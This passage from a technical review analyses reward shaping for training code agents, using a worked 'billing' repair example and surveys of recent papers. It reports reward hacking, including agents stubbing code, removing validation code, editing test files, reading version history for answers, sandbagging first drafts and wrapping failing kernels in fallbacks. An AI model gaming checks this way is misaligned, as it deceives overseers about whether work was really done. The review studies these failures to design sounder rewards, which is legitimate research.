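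The theorem also holds at each separate decision. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the paper, gives the proof. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. This value satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits it into the next reward R and the discounted value of what follows:

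```
Q(s,a) = E[ R + γ max Q(s′,a′) ]
```

E means the average over possible next states, and max picks the best next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the brackets, gives

```
Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′,a′) − Φ(s′)) ]
```

This is the Bellman equation for the task with the shaping reward added, where Q − Φ replaces Q. Shaping therefore changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the same. The same identity holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

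For `billing`, the theorem means a test that catches the stub is now enough to put the honest path ahead. With an outcome reward of 1, the honest path totals 5.656 and the stub 5. Any positive outcome reward would put the honest path ahead, whereas under the discounted change in the count it had to be above 13.8. When Wu and colleagues added a potential-based reward to the outcome reward, they saw the same protection in practice, with their models staying close to the best strategy.

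Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy score best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about how the environment works. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave show in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) that this still holds when the designer knows certain moves are impossible, as long as the agent can choose between the remaining moves. They compare potential-based shaping to a force field like gravity, where the energy needed for a journey depends only on its start and end points.

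Given the converse, another rule may still be harmless in a particular project, but the designer has to check each case, which for code means thinking of everything an agent might do.

### Ignoring rises in the count

To avoid penalizing fixes that reveal more errors, a designer might reward decreases in the error count and ignore increases. Without discounting, the honest path then earns 0 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 40, and the stub earns 5.

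Although this rule is meant to encourage the correct fix, it also rewards the agent for undoing the rename. The count falls from 40 to 5, which earns 35, and the project is back where it started. Repeating the rename and reversal brings the total to 70 after four changes, more than the complete repair earns in five. Discounting doesn't solve the problem. With γ = 0.9, one rename and one reversal earn 31.5, slightly more than the 30.95 for the complete repair. The agent could also earn rewards by adding new errors and removing them.

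The best-known case of this failure involves a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned rewards while riding towards the goal and lost nothing while riding back. Ng and colleagues trace several such "bugs" to rewards that don't have the potential-based form.

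Klassen reduces the bicycle problem to a short line of positions. Every move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and moving towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. One move forward and one back earn 3 − 2 = 1 in total, so without discounting the rider can do better by going back and forth indefinitely than by finishing. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each position towards the goal, every move back also loses 3. The pair of moves then earns −2, the same as without a bonus.

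Individual moves around a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the theorem fixes only the discounted total, so no loop can raise an agent's score above what the original task would give it.

The danger is greater when nobody checks the form of a reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes rewards written by a language model, which lack the potential-based form and therefore its guarantee. If an agent can collect a bonus at every step, longer runs or a delayed finish may score higher. A one-time bonus doesn't accumulate, but it can still change which run scores best.

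### Comparing each count with the best so far

Another way to stop an agent from gaining reward by looping is to set the reward for each change to the lowest earlier error count in the run minus the new count. On the honest path, that lowest count stays at 5 until the final change. The five changes score −35, −25, −15, −5 and 5, for an undiscounted total of −75, while the stub scores 5.

The rule penalizes the agent after every change made while the error count is above its old best, even a change that removes ten errors. Working more carefully therefore makes the total worse. If the agent corrected the 40 calls one at a time and ran the checker after each correction, the honest repair would total −615.

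Barrett, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Exploratory Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, used a gentler version. Their agent had to divide the points of a network into two groups so as to maximize the total weight of the links between the groups. The researchers rewarded it for beating its best result so far but didn't penalize worse results, because they wanted it to keep exploring. They also gave it a small bonus for each new local optimum.

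Without that bonus, the same rule gives the honest `billing` path 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5. The total of 5 equals the stub's, and renaming the file back and forth earns nothing. With discounting at γ = 0.9, the honest total falls to 3.28, so the shorter path still scores higher.

This version requires the agent to know its best earlier result. Otherwise, the same code could earn a reward in one run and nothing in another, and the agent couldn't tell why. Barrett and colleagues gave their agent that result and other details, such as the number of steps left. Without this information, it did worse than an older method that could never reverse a choice. That test also replaced the reward with the plain change in the result, so it doesn't show how much the reward mattered.

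The table shows what each change contributes to the total, after any discounting. The outcome rewards assume that the final check misses the stub.

| Reward rule | Rename | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 | Honest total | Stub total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only, no discount | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Outcome only, γ = 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.656 | 0.656 | 1 |
| Change in count, no discount | −35 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
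| Change in count, γ = 0.9 | −35 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.29 | 6.56 | −4.05 | 5 |
| Potential-based shaping, γ = 0.9 | −31 | 11.7 | 9.72 | 8.02 | 6.56 | 5 | 5 |
| Falls only, no discount | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 5 |
| Best count so far, no discount | −35 | −25 | −15 | −5 | 5 | −75 | 5 |

All the progress rewards in the table use the same error counts, yet the honest total ranges from −75 to 40. A published system that rewards a code model for progress may therefore teach it to avoid revealing fixes or may not, depending on the exact formula, the discount factor and how runs end.

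### Runs that stop before the repair is finished

The proof for finite runs requires a final state with a score of zero. Both `billing` paths meet this condition because they end with no errors. Many training runs don't, because training usually limits the number of steps or the time.

Suppose a run stops right after the rename, with 40 errors showing. If the last state keeps its score of −40, the shaping total is 5 − 0.9 × 40 = −31. A run that stops after the first batch totals −19.3, and one that stops after the second totals −9.58. If the agent instead spends its first step reading a file and is then cut off, the count stays at 5 and it earns 5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5. Shaping would then teach an agent not to start the repair when it has too few steps to finish it.

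Grześ shows how this can reverse an agent's choice. In his example, an agent can finish in one of two states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a score of 10, while the second gives no reward and has a score of 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shaped rewards are 109 and 900, so the agent learns to finish in the second state. This happens at any discount factor above about 0.1.

The remedy is to set the last state's score to zero whenever a run stops, including at a step limit. The interrupted rename then earns 5 − 0.9 × 0 = 5, the same shaping total as the finished repair, even though it leaves the project with 40 errors. This is acceptable because the outcome reward is meant to measure the result, and it is 0 for the interrupted run and 0.656 for the finished one. In a run that continues past the rename, the same code can keep its score of −40.

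*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes a zero score at the end of a run as the only requirement on the potential when runs are finite. A reward equal to the change in the error count needs the same correction even without discounting, because a run that stops at 40 errors would otherwise total −35.

### Learning speed and exploration

The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but the agent still has to find that policy. Even with this shaping, the agent receives a reward of −31 right after the rename.

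With an outcome reward of 1 for the finished repair, the rename's true value under shaping is 5.656. That is the immediate reward of −31 plus 0.9 times 40.73, the value of the 40-error state to an agent that knows how to finish from there. An agent that has never finished from that state has no reason to value it so highly, so it may stop trying the rename and never learn what follows the peak.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several standard learning methods, potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the agent's starting estimates. If those estimates would otherwise be zero, shaping by error count is like starting the agent with an estimate of −5 for a program with five errors and −40 for one with 40. Experience can correct these estimates, but early in training they steer the agent away from the rename. Bahrpeyma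 cautions that the equivalence doesn't automatically extend to neural networks, so it is only a rough guide to how a language model would learn.

Starting estimates can greatly affect learning even when the scores are perfect. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using each square's true value as its score. The agent quickly learned a good route when its starting estimates were 0.01, but had not settled on one after 100,000 training steps when they were 1 or −1.

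Müller and Kudenko also show that individual shaping rewards can have the wrong sign. In the `billing` project, an agent that makes no change while 40 errors are showing earns 40 − 36 = 4. If it adds four errors, it still earns 0.4. Later penalties cancel these gains, but an agent at the start of training hasn't learned that.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* reports that scores based on distance or completed subgoals can substantially reduce learning time. However, in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three earlier methods that add exploration bonuses while preserving the best policy. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are rare, none did better than an ordinary exploration bonus without that guarantee.

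Potential-based shaping can help only if training evaluates individual steps as well as the total scores of complete runs. If training compares only the total scores of runs on the same task, shaping adds 5 to every `billing` run and leaves the differences between them unchanged.

A better score would reduce the penalty at the peak. Klassen notes that the ideal score for a state is the total reward an agent could still earn from it, and some researchers train models to estimate something similar. For `billing`, even the number of faults would be a better guide than the number of reports, although no checker can report it. The rename reduces the faults from 41 to 40, so it would earn 41 − 36 = 5 instead of −31.

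### A final check that accepts stubs

Potential-based shaping would not favour the honest repair even with a perfect count of the faults. With the final score set to zero, both paths would earn a shaping total of 41, although the stub leaves all 41 faults in place. The theorem guarantees this, because shaping that could favour one path over the other could also change the best policy.

If the final check accepts the stub, stubbing is the best policy under the discounted outcome reward, and shaping doesn't change that. With the error count as the score, the honest path totals 5.656 and the stub totals 6. Without the discount, both total 6, so the agent still has no reason to do the harder work. A test that requires a correct invoice changes the outcome reward. It lowers the stub's total to 5, so the honest repair scores higher with or without the discount.

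## Training code models on changes in test results

Seven papers from 2025 and 2026 describe their training rewards in enough detail to work out how each would treat a revealing fix. Four reward a model for the number of tests its code passes, and the other three mainly reward the final result. None rewards a fall in the number of compiler errors, the measure that made the `billing` rename look so bad. This matters because a revealing fix usually raises the pass rate on a fixed set of tests or leaves it unchanged.

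### Rewards for improving on an earlier program

Competitive programming problems suit this kind of training, since each solution is one short program and each problem comes with fixed tests. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, trained two models with 8 billion parameters, R1-Distill and Qwen3, on 5,853 such problems. The model wrote a program, saw one test that it failed, and wrote a new version. Two parts of the reward depended on test results:

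```
correctness =  1.0   if every test passes
               0.2   if at least half pass
               0.0   if some pass, but fewer than half
              -0.1   if none pass

improvement =  0.1 × (new pass rate − best earlier pass rate)
```

A third part covers the format of the answer and the length of the model's reasoning. The improvement term compares each program with the best so far, but its effect is small. If the best earlier program passed 60% of the tests and the new one passes 40%, the term subtracts 0.02. The correctness score falls by ten times as much, from 0.2 to 0, because the new program passes fewer than half of the tests.

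Chen and colleagues had first tried the plain pass rate as the correctness score. In those preliminary runs, the models learned to keep writing partly correct programs, though the paper gives no figures for this. The plain pass rate encourages such programs because one that passes 80% of the tests earns 0.8, most of the full reward, whereas the stepped score gives it 0.2.

With the stepped score, success rates on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, rose from 32.3% to 38.5% for Qwen3 and from 22.7% to 31.7% for R1-Distill. None of the reported comparisons isolates the improvement term, so its share of these gains is unknown.

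For a fix that reveals hidden errors, how the training assigned credit matters more than the improvement term. The researchers saved unfinished sequences of attempts, had the model write only the next program, and scored that program alone. An attempt therefore got no credit for any later progress it made possible, as if the discount factor were zero.

Chen and colleagues justify this with one-step recoverability: each turn produces a whole new program, so a bad attempt never prevents the next one from being perfect. That is reasonable for short programs, but less so for the `billing` project if the agent can't find the 40 wrong calls until the checker lists them, because then the best available next step leaves 40 errors showing. They accept that some situations are not recoverable in one step, and they leave repository tasks to future work.

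### Correct programs that appear to fail

Chen and colleagues also tested how models respond when a correct program seems to be wrong. In 184 problems, they swapped the expected outputs of two tests, so a correct program would fail both. All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, became less accurate over successive turns. The models often changed correct programs to pass an incorrect test.

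Training increased the number of turns in which a model changed its program and then passed a false test it had just failed, from 229 to 855 for Qwen3 and from 61 to 196 for R1-Distill. Part of the rise may reflect greater skill, because a program counted only if it also passed all the genuine tests that the model could learn about during the task. But the trained Qwen3's accuracy also fell from 47.0% to 41.4% over eight turns of revision.

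The researchers then added examples with false test results to the training data, while still rewarding programs for being correct. The count for Qwen3 fell from 855 to 85, and its accuracy now rose by 2.8 points over the eight turns instead of falling.

This is some of the best available evidence that training on test results can make a model quicker to abandon correct code. The training had several stages and rewards, so the improvement term may not have been responsible. The situation also differs from a revealing fix, where the new errors are real and the agent should respond to them without undoing the repair. Still, trainers could use the same method for revealing fixes by adding examples in which a correct repair exposes more errors and the right response is to continue.

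### Penalizing tests lost between attempts

Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to revise their own Python programs. Their method is called CoCoS. The model writes a program, receives a fixed instruction to correct it, and writes a second version without seeing any test results. If r₁ and r₂ are the pass rates of the two programs, the reward is

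```
R = 0.5 × r₁ + (r₂ − r₁)
```

The part in brackets is negative if the second program passes fewer tests than the first. But the whole formula simplifies to r₂ − 0.5 × r₁, so a better first program lowers the reward for a given second program. A model that goes from passing 60% of the tests to passing 100% earns 0.7, while one that passes every test both times earns 0.5.

Cho and colleagues chose the discount factor of 0.5 by experiment. When they set it to 0, which leaves only the difference between the two pass rates, models often learned to write a worse first program to increase that difference. At 0.5 the incentive to do this is half as strong, and it did not dominate. The trained Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 45.0% of problems at the first attempt, close to the best of the methods they compared. Presumably, a good first draft makes a good second one more likely, and this outweighs the incentive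 to start badly.

Extended to more than two turns, the formula gives every pass rate except the last a negative weight. If a revealing fix lowered the pass rate in the middle of a repair, the total would therefore not fall as long as the model recovered by the end, and only a drop on the final turn would reduce it.

Cho and colleagues compared this reward with a binary one, which gives a program 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with each reward and tested the results on three sets of problems. The figures are percentages.

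| Problem set | Reward | Solved, first attempt | Solved, second attempt | Tests fixed | Tests lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Binary | 45.0 | 51.2 | 10.5 | 3.4 |
| MBPP | Pass rate | 45.0 | 54.2 | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| HumanEval | Binary | 24.4 | 27.4 | 9.6 | 5.0 |
| HumanEval | Pass rate | 29.3 | 32.3 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| ODEX | Binary | 23.0 | 25.7 | 9.8 | 3.9 |
| ODEX | Pass rate | 23.0 | 28.9 | 34.2 | 0.0 |

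The model trained with the pass-rate reward lost fewer passing tests on all three sets. (The paper's text puts the binary reward's losses on ODEX at around 40%, but its table lists 3.9.) The effect on repairs was less consistent. On HumanEval, the pass-rate model fixed about half as many tests as the binary-reward model, and both gained three points between attempts. The pass-rate model may have become more cautious about changing its code, but it also started from a higher score and so had less to fix.

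### No reward for a repair that breaks a passing test

*An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule. Its framework, FixAudit, trains one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, for two roles. As the Fixer, the model repairs a program that fails a test, and as the Auditor, it reads the repaired program and writes new tests to expose any remaining bugs.

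In the first round, the Fixer earns 1 if its repair passes the failing test and every test that the old program passed. Otherwise it earns 0. The second round also pays for partial progress:

```
reward = 0                                    if any passing test breaks
         min(1, 0.1 × newly passing tests)
           + 1 if every hidden test passes    otherwise
```

A second-round repair that makes eight more tests pass earns 0.8, or nothing if it also breaks one test. This rule is severe, but inaction is no safer, because a Fixer that leaves the program unchanged also earns nothing.

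The Auditor's reward is unusual because it is given for exposing hidden bugs. The Auditor receives it for writing a test that has the correct expected output and that the current program fails. In one problem, the task was to find the integer closest to X that was not on a list of excluded numbers. The Fixer's first repair passed every public test but wrongly ruled out 0 as an answer. The Auditor then wrote a test with X = 1 and 1 excluded, for which the correct answer is 0 but the program printed 2. The number of known failures rose from zero to one, although the code had not changed.

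This does not lower the Fixer's reward, because its regression check covers only tests that the old program passed. FixAudit thus separates exposing faults from repairing them, and rewards both.

The trained model solved an average of 34.7% of problems across four benchmarks, compared with 13.4% for the same model without training and 25.2% for an untrained model with 32 billion parameters. When Tang and colleagues kept only the first round of Fixer training, the average fell to 26.3%, so the extra tests and the second round helped considerably. They also tried five other reduced versions, but all six kept the ban on regressions, so the ban's contribution is unknown.

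### Gains and losses in repository work

*CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that resolve issues in Python repositories, a task much closer to the `billing` repair. Each issue comes with hidden tests. A few fail at the start and check the requested change, while a larger number already pass and check that existing behaviour still works.

This imbalance distorts a reward based on the plain pass rate. Suppose 95 of 100 tests pass at the start. A patch that makes the other five pass but breaks ten scores 0.90, which is lower than the 0.95 for a patch that does nothing.

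Xu and colleagues measured this effect while training the model Qwen3-30B on 4,455 issues. Under the plain pass rate, the average penalty for a regression was 3.71 times the average reward for progress. The model made eight attempts at each issue, and training reinforced those that scored above the average of the others. Of the reinforced attempts, 58.3% had not changed the pass rate, and the model's performance soon collapsed.

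Their alternative gives each test a weight that depends on how the eight attempts did. It first groups tests that the same attempts passed and failed, and groups attempts that had identical results. The weight of a group of tests is

```
d = share of distinct attempt groups that fail these tests
w = d ÷ (sum of d over all test groups)
```

Tests that every attempt passes get no weight. In the example above, suppose the attempts fall into three groups: those that do nothing, those that fix five tests and break ten, and those that are fully correct. The 85 tests that always pass have no weight. The five tests for the requested change fail only in the first group, and the ten broken tests fail only in the second, so each set of tests has a weight of one half. The patch that does nothing and the patch that breaks ten tests now both score 0.5, and the correct patch scores 1.

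With this method, the penalty for a regression averaged 1.08 times the reward for progress, and 81.6% of the reinforced attempts had made real progress. The trained model resolved 38.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 34.6% after training with a binary reward and 26.0% before training.

These results are the clearest evidence in the seven papers that a progress reward can teach an agent to avoid making changes. However, they show caution about breaking tests that had passed, not about exposing faults through a repair. The imbalance between the two kinds of test was also not the only problem with the plain pass rate. When Xu and colleagues balanced the two kinds without their other adjustments, the reward prevented the collapse, but the model scored 34.5%, no better than with the binary reward.

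CodeLift also gives credit for work within a run. When the agent runs its own tests, the system saves a snapshot of the code and later scores it on the hidden tests. The work leading up to a snapshot earns the snapshot's score minus the average final score of the other attempts, so useful work keeps its credit even if the agent later breaks it. Adding this method raised the result on SWE-bench Verified from 35.8% to 38.3%.

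The same step could penalize a repair that makes things worse before making them better. Suppose the other attempts average 0.5, and one run drops to 0.3 after a necessary change and then finishes at 1. The work up to the drop gets −0.2, whereas without snapshots it would have shared the run's final credit of 0.5. But if a change alters no hidden test's result, CodeLift doesn't score it separately, and the change shares the credit for the next edits that do alter a result. This protects a revealing fix that only lets the agent see the next set of faults.

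### Rewards for the final result

Rewards for the final result don't penalize any temporary rise in errors, but they leave agents free to reach that result by suppression.

Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair*, trained Qwen3-32B to repair broken builds at LinkedIn. In the full version of their system, the agent receives a reward of 1 if the build succeeds and a second language model, acting as judge, approves the change, and 0 otherwise. The reward is not discounted, so a long successful repair earns as much as a short one if it finishes within the limits.

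The harness in the full system also suits revealing fixes. It keeps a patch that leads to a new and distinct error, then starts work on that error, but discards a patch if the error resembles the original one. This is nearly the opposite of SWE-agent's edit check. However, the harness can't distinguish an error the patch exposed from one the patch caused, so it would keep the patch in either case.

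The full system was too slow for reinforcement learning, so Zhu and colleagues used a simplified version without the judge and checked only some results by hand. After 1,000 training steps, the success rate on test problems had risen from 17% to 24%. When they extended training to 3,000 steps, it reached 65%, but the agent did this by removing validation code. They concluded that the reward needed something like the judge.

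In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) trained agents based on Qwen3-Coder-30B to repair compilation failures from an internal build system. The reward is 0 for code that doesn't compile, 0.5 for code that compiles, and 1 if a language model also judges that the code does the same thing as a reference repair based on the developer's own.

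The researchers compared this with two simpler rewards. When they rewarded only compilation, the share of attempts that compiled rose early and then fell back, while the share of correct repairs did not improve. When they removed the half credit and rewarded only correct repairs, accuracy ended at 47.5% instead of 48.0%, a difference of two tasks out of 400. The half credit had a somewhat larger effect on compilation, which succeeded in about 86% of tasks with it and 84% without it.

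Half credit can encourage stubbing when the honest repair is hard. In a compiled version of the `billing` project, a stub earns 0.5 and an unfinished honest repair earns 0, because it doesn't compile. An agent that would complete the honest repair less than half the time earns more on average by stubbing. If only correct repairs earned a reward, the stub would never be the better choice. The argument for half credit is that it gives the model something to learn from early in training, when almost no repair is correct.

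Li and colleagues then had a language model score each step of the runs that compiled, with the whole run in view. The scores changed how much each step contributed to the update, but not the run's total reward. Accuracy rose from 48% to 53%, and the average run shortened from 23.5 steps to 17.0. The scoring model could in principle recognize a revealing fix as useful, since it also sees the repairs that followed, but the paper doesn't report whether it did.

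*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the strictest result-only reward, giving an agent 1 if its final code passes the task's checks and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B on 2,699 repository tasks in three separate harnesses. In the OpenHands harness, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 64.0% to 70.4%.

Du and colleagues also recorded how often agents tried to get around the checks before the team added defences. Agents edited test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4%. They read the project's version history, which could contain the answer, at rates of 4.6% to 20.5%, and downloaded the reference fix in 1.9% of cases. Some test edits may have been legitimate, such as when the requested change made a test outdated, but the team classed them as shortcuts. The team now withholds the tests until grading and reverses any edits to test files.

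Du and colleagues acknowledge that a result-only reward also gives an agent little guidance on handling errors along the way. Over the OpenHands run, the share of attempts in which the agent reread a file after editing it rose from 73.6% to 98.1%. But among attempts in which a command failed, the share that went on to solve the task rose only from 63.9% to 66.8%.

### How each reward would treat a revealing fix

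None of the seven papers tested how its reward affects revealing fixes, so the effect has to be inferred from the reward formulas. All four test-based rewards would favour repairing the broken module in the earlier 50-test example, because the repair raised the pass rate.

The rewards differ in two less favourable situations. A repair may temporarily break a passing test, for example when an agent has changed a function but not yet all the code that calls it. Or the project may be in a compiled language, where no test can run until every compiler error is fixed.

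| Reward | A passing test fails until the repair is finished | Nothing builds until the repair is finished |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Penalizes the step if the pass rate falls | Scores the step below a stub that builds |
| Cho and colleagues | No penalty if a later attempt recovers | No penalty if a later attempt recovers |
| Tang and colleagues | Gives the step nothing | Gives the step nothing, but can reward a stub |
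| Xu and colleagues | Gives the step less credit if a snapshot catches the failure | Step shares credit with the edits that follow |
| Zhu and colleagues | No penalty | No penalty, but a stub may pass without a judge |
| Li and colleagues | No penalty | No penalty, but a stub earns half |
| Du and colleagues | No penalty | No penalty |

The compiled case shows how a harmless rule could become harmful in a new setting. Suppose the `billing` project doesn't build, and 10 of its 50 tests are unrelated to billing. After the rename, it still doesn't build and every test fails. After the stub, it builds and those 10 tests pass. The test-based parts of the reward in Chen and colleagues come to −0.1 for the rename and 0.02 for the stub. The second-round reward in Tang and colleagues is 0 for the rename and 1 for the stub. Either reward would train an agent to prefer suppression if it scored the two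 changes separately.

Both teams' models rewrote short Python programs as a whole, so they could make all the necessary changes before the result was scored. Masked errors matter much less there than in a large build, which neither team designed its reward for. Reusing a step-by-step reward from contest problems to train agents on repository builds is therefore risky.

### The case for punishing regressions

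Ignoring lost tests to protect revealing fixes would be a mistake, because models often damage code when they revise it. When Cho and colleagues asked an untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B to criticize and refine its own programs, it corrected its solutions to 2.8% of the problems and broke working solutions to 8.4%. With feedback from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, it corrected 7.0% but still broke 9.0%. RepoClean showed that larger agents also break working code, and the damage tends to persist into later tasks.

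Training can reduce regressions with almost no loss of repairs. Cho and colleagues tested an earlier method, Self-Corrector, which fixed incorrect solutions to 11.2% of the MBPP problems but broke correct solutions to 6.2%. CoCoS fixed 11.0% and broke only 1.8%.

Penalizing regressions also need not penalize a fix that reveals a masked fault. A test affected by the masked fault fails or cannot run both before and after the blocking fault is repaired. A rule like FixAudit's, which counts only tests that passed before, ignores such a test, but a rule that counts all reported errors would penalize the agent for it.

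The main exception is a test that passed only because the module was broken. If a training task has a reference solution, the trainer can exclude such tests because they would fail on that solution too. A good repair may also break other tests temporarily, and the trainer can allow for this by checking for regressions only when the agent submits its work, instead of after every edit.

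## Kevin: rewarding a poor attempt for what follows it

Training could protect a revealing fix by giving it some credit for the progress it makes possible. The closest published comparison of ways to do this comes from a different task, writing fast programs for graphics processors. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) trained a model of the same name to write these programs over several attempts. An early attempt could fail and still lead to a fast program later, so the researchers had to decide how much credit it should get for the later success.

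### The task and the score

A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, for example to multiply two matrices. In each task, the model received a calculation written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. It had to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's language for its processors, that produced the same results in less time. Baronio and colleagues trained the model on 180 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark. Half were single operations and half were short sequences of operations. They tested it on 20 other KernelBench tasks and 80 new ones in the same style.

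Each kernel received this score:

```
score = 0                                           if the kernel is wrong
        0.3 + (PyTorch's time ÷ the kernel's time)  if it is correct
```

A correct kernel scores 0.8 if it runs at half PyTorch's speed and 1.3 if it runs as fast as PyTorch. In small trials, a weight of 1 on correctness instead of 0.3 led the model to neglect speed. A weight of 0 didn't work well either.

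The researchers first trained the starting model, QwQ-32B, on single attempts. Its scores stopped rising after about 50 training steps. Many of its kernels were one syntax or compilation fix away from working, but they scored 0, so training discouraged them.

The model then had four attempts per run. Before each new attempt, it saw its earlier kernels, short summaries of its changes, and the resulting compiler errors, test failures or speeds. It made 16 runs at each task, and training reinforced the attempts whose reward was above the average for that task's 64 attempts.

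### Three ways to assign credit

The simplest rule gives each attempt its own score. A second gives every attempt the best score of the run. A third combines an attempt's own score with the later ones, discounted by γ for each attempt in between. It can add the discounted scores or take the largest.

Suppose a run of three attempts scores 0, 0.8 and 1.5. The first kernel fails, the second works but runs at half PyTorch's speed, and the third is 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch. With γ = 0.4, the failed attempt's discounted sum is 0 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 1.5 = 0.56.

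| Credit rule | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Best score of the run | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Discounted sum | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Discounted maximum | 0.32 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Whether a reward of 0.56 encourages the failed attempt depends on the other runs. If the other 15 runs failed throughout, the average reward is about 0.07 and training reinforces the attempt. If the average is 1, training discourages it, though less than it discourages a failure with no later success. Under the first rule, a failed attempt can never score above average.

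Baronio and colleagues tried the first two rules early on and rejected both. They write that scoring each attempt separately failed to reward poor early attempts that led to fast kernels, and that giving every attempt the best score ignored what each had contributed. In an appendix, they add that training on the best score would waste data, because they would have to discard every attempt after the best one. They also decided against using the last score, because the last kernel may be wrong as a result of the model trying something more ambitious.

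These are sensible arguments, but the paper gives no results for either rejected rule, even in its appendices. The researchers may have rejected the rules because of what they saw in early, unpublished runs.

The researchers did publish curves for the discounted rules, comparing the sum and the maximum at γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.8. The model trained with the sum at γ = 0.4 improved most over eight attempts, although its first attempts were worse. The maximum at γ = 0.8 did better when the model had fewer attempts. They chose the sum at γ = 0.4 for the final model. Full training runs took several days, so they stopped the comparisons after 40 to 50 steps and left more exhaustive ones to future work.

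### The final comparison

In the main test, each model made 16 runs at each of the 100 test tasks, with eight attempts per run. Kevin and the model trained on single attempts both found a correct kernel for 82% of tasks. Kevin's best kernels across the 16 runs averaged 1.10 times PyTorch's speed, compared with 0.85 for the other model's, counting unsolved tasks as 0. The gap was smaller in a typical run, where Kevin averaged 0.40 and the other model 0.35.

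When the models instead made 128 separate first attempts, the model trained on single attempts produced slightly faster kernels (0.70 compared with 0.65), so Kevin's advantage depended on building on earlier attempts. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the credit rule, because only Kevin had learned from compiler and test feedback during training.

One of Kevin's test runs shows both a strength and a weakness of the rule. Its first kernel ran at 1.06 times PyTorch's speed, the second did not compile, the third ran at 0.61 and the fourth at 1.19. The next two made no measurable difference. The seventh reached 1.93, and the eighth was wrong.

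If this had been a training run, the discounted sum would have given the slow third attempt 1.90, more than the 1.66 for the faster first one. That seems right, because the third attempt introduced the idea that worked in the fourth. But the rule rewards an attempt for coming before a good one, whether or not it helped. The sixth attempt achieved nothing measurable, yet it would have received 2.38, more than the 2.23 for the seventh, which made the big gain.

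### Rewarding kernels that compile

Baronio and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for kernels that compiled or ran, even if their results were wrong. The model then optimized for these intermediate goals and produced kernels that compiled but did not work. The paper doesn't report how large the reward was or how often this happened.

The full score also had loopholes. Some models copied the PyTorch code, or wrapped a broken kernel in code that fell back on PyTorch when the kernel failed. Like the stub in the `billing` project, these programs passed the check without doing the work. The researchers scored them 0.

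Several later projects reward compilation anyway. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) gives 0.4 for compiling, 1.0 for correct results and up to 1.5 for speed, arguing that partial credit matters when few kernels work. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari, 2026) subtracts 3 points if a kernel doesn't compile and at most 2 if it compiles but fails tests. *MusaCoder* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to Kevin, giving −1 to a kernel that compiles but passes no tests, the same as to one that doesn't compile. Kevin's failure may therefore have depended on the size of the reward or on the starting model.

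Kevin's use of the raw speedup in its reward is also questionable. *CUDA Agent* (2026) compared a raw speedup reward with fixed rewards for reaching speed milestones. Correctness was similar, but the milestone rewards led to much faster code.

### Later tests of the credit rule

In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide some of the evidence missing from *Kevin*. They trained models to write kernels in Triton, a simpler language than CUDA, over three attempts. They kept the sum of current and later scores but set γ to 1, so later scores counted in full. They also tested γ = 0, which counts only each attempt's own score.

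In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, first attempts became substantially worse with γ = 0, when later scores didn't count. This supports the decision by Baronio and colleagues to reject per-attempt scoring, though their aim was somewhat different: they wanted to give poor attempts credit for later success. One likely reason for the drop is that when later scores do count, a good first kernel can earn its score three times if the model keeps it, which strongly rewards getting it right immediately.

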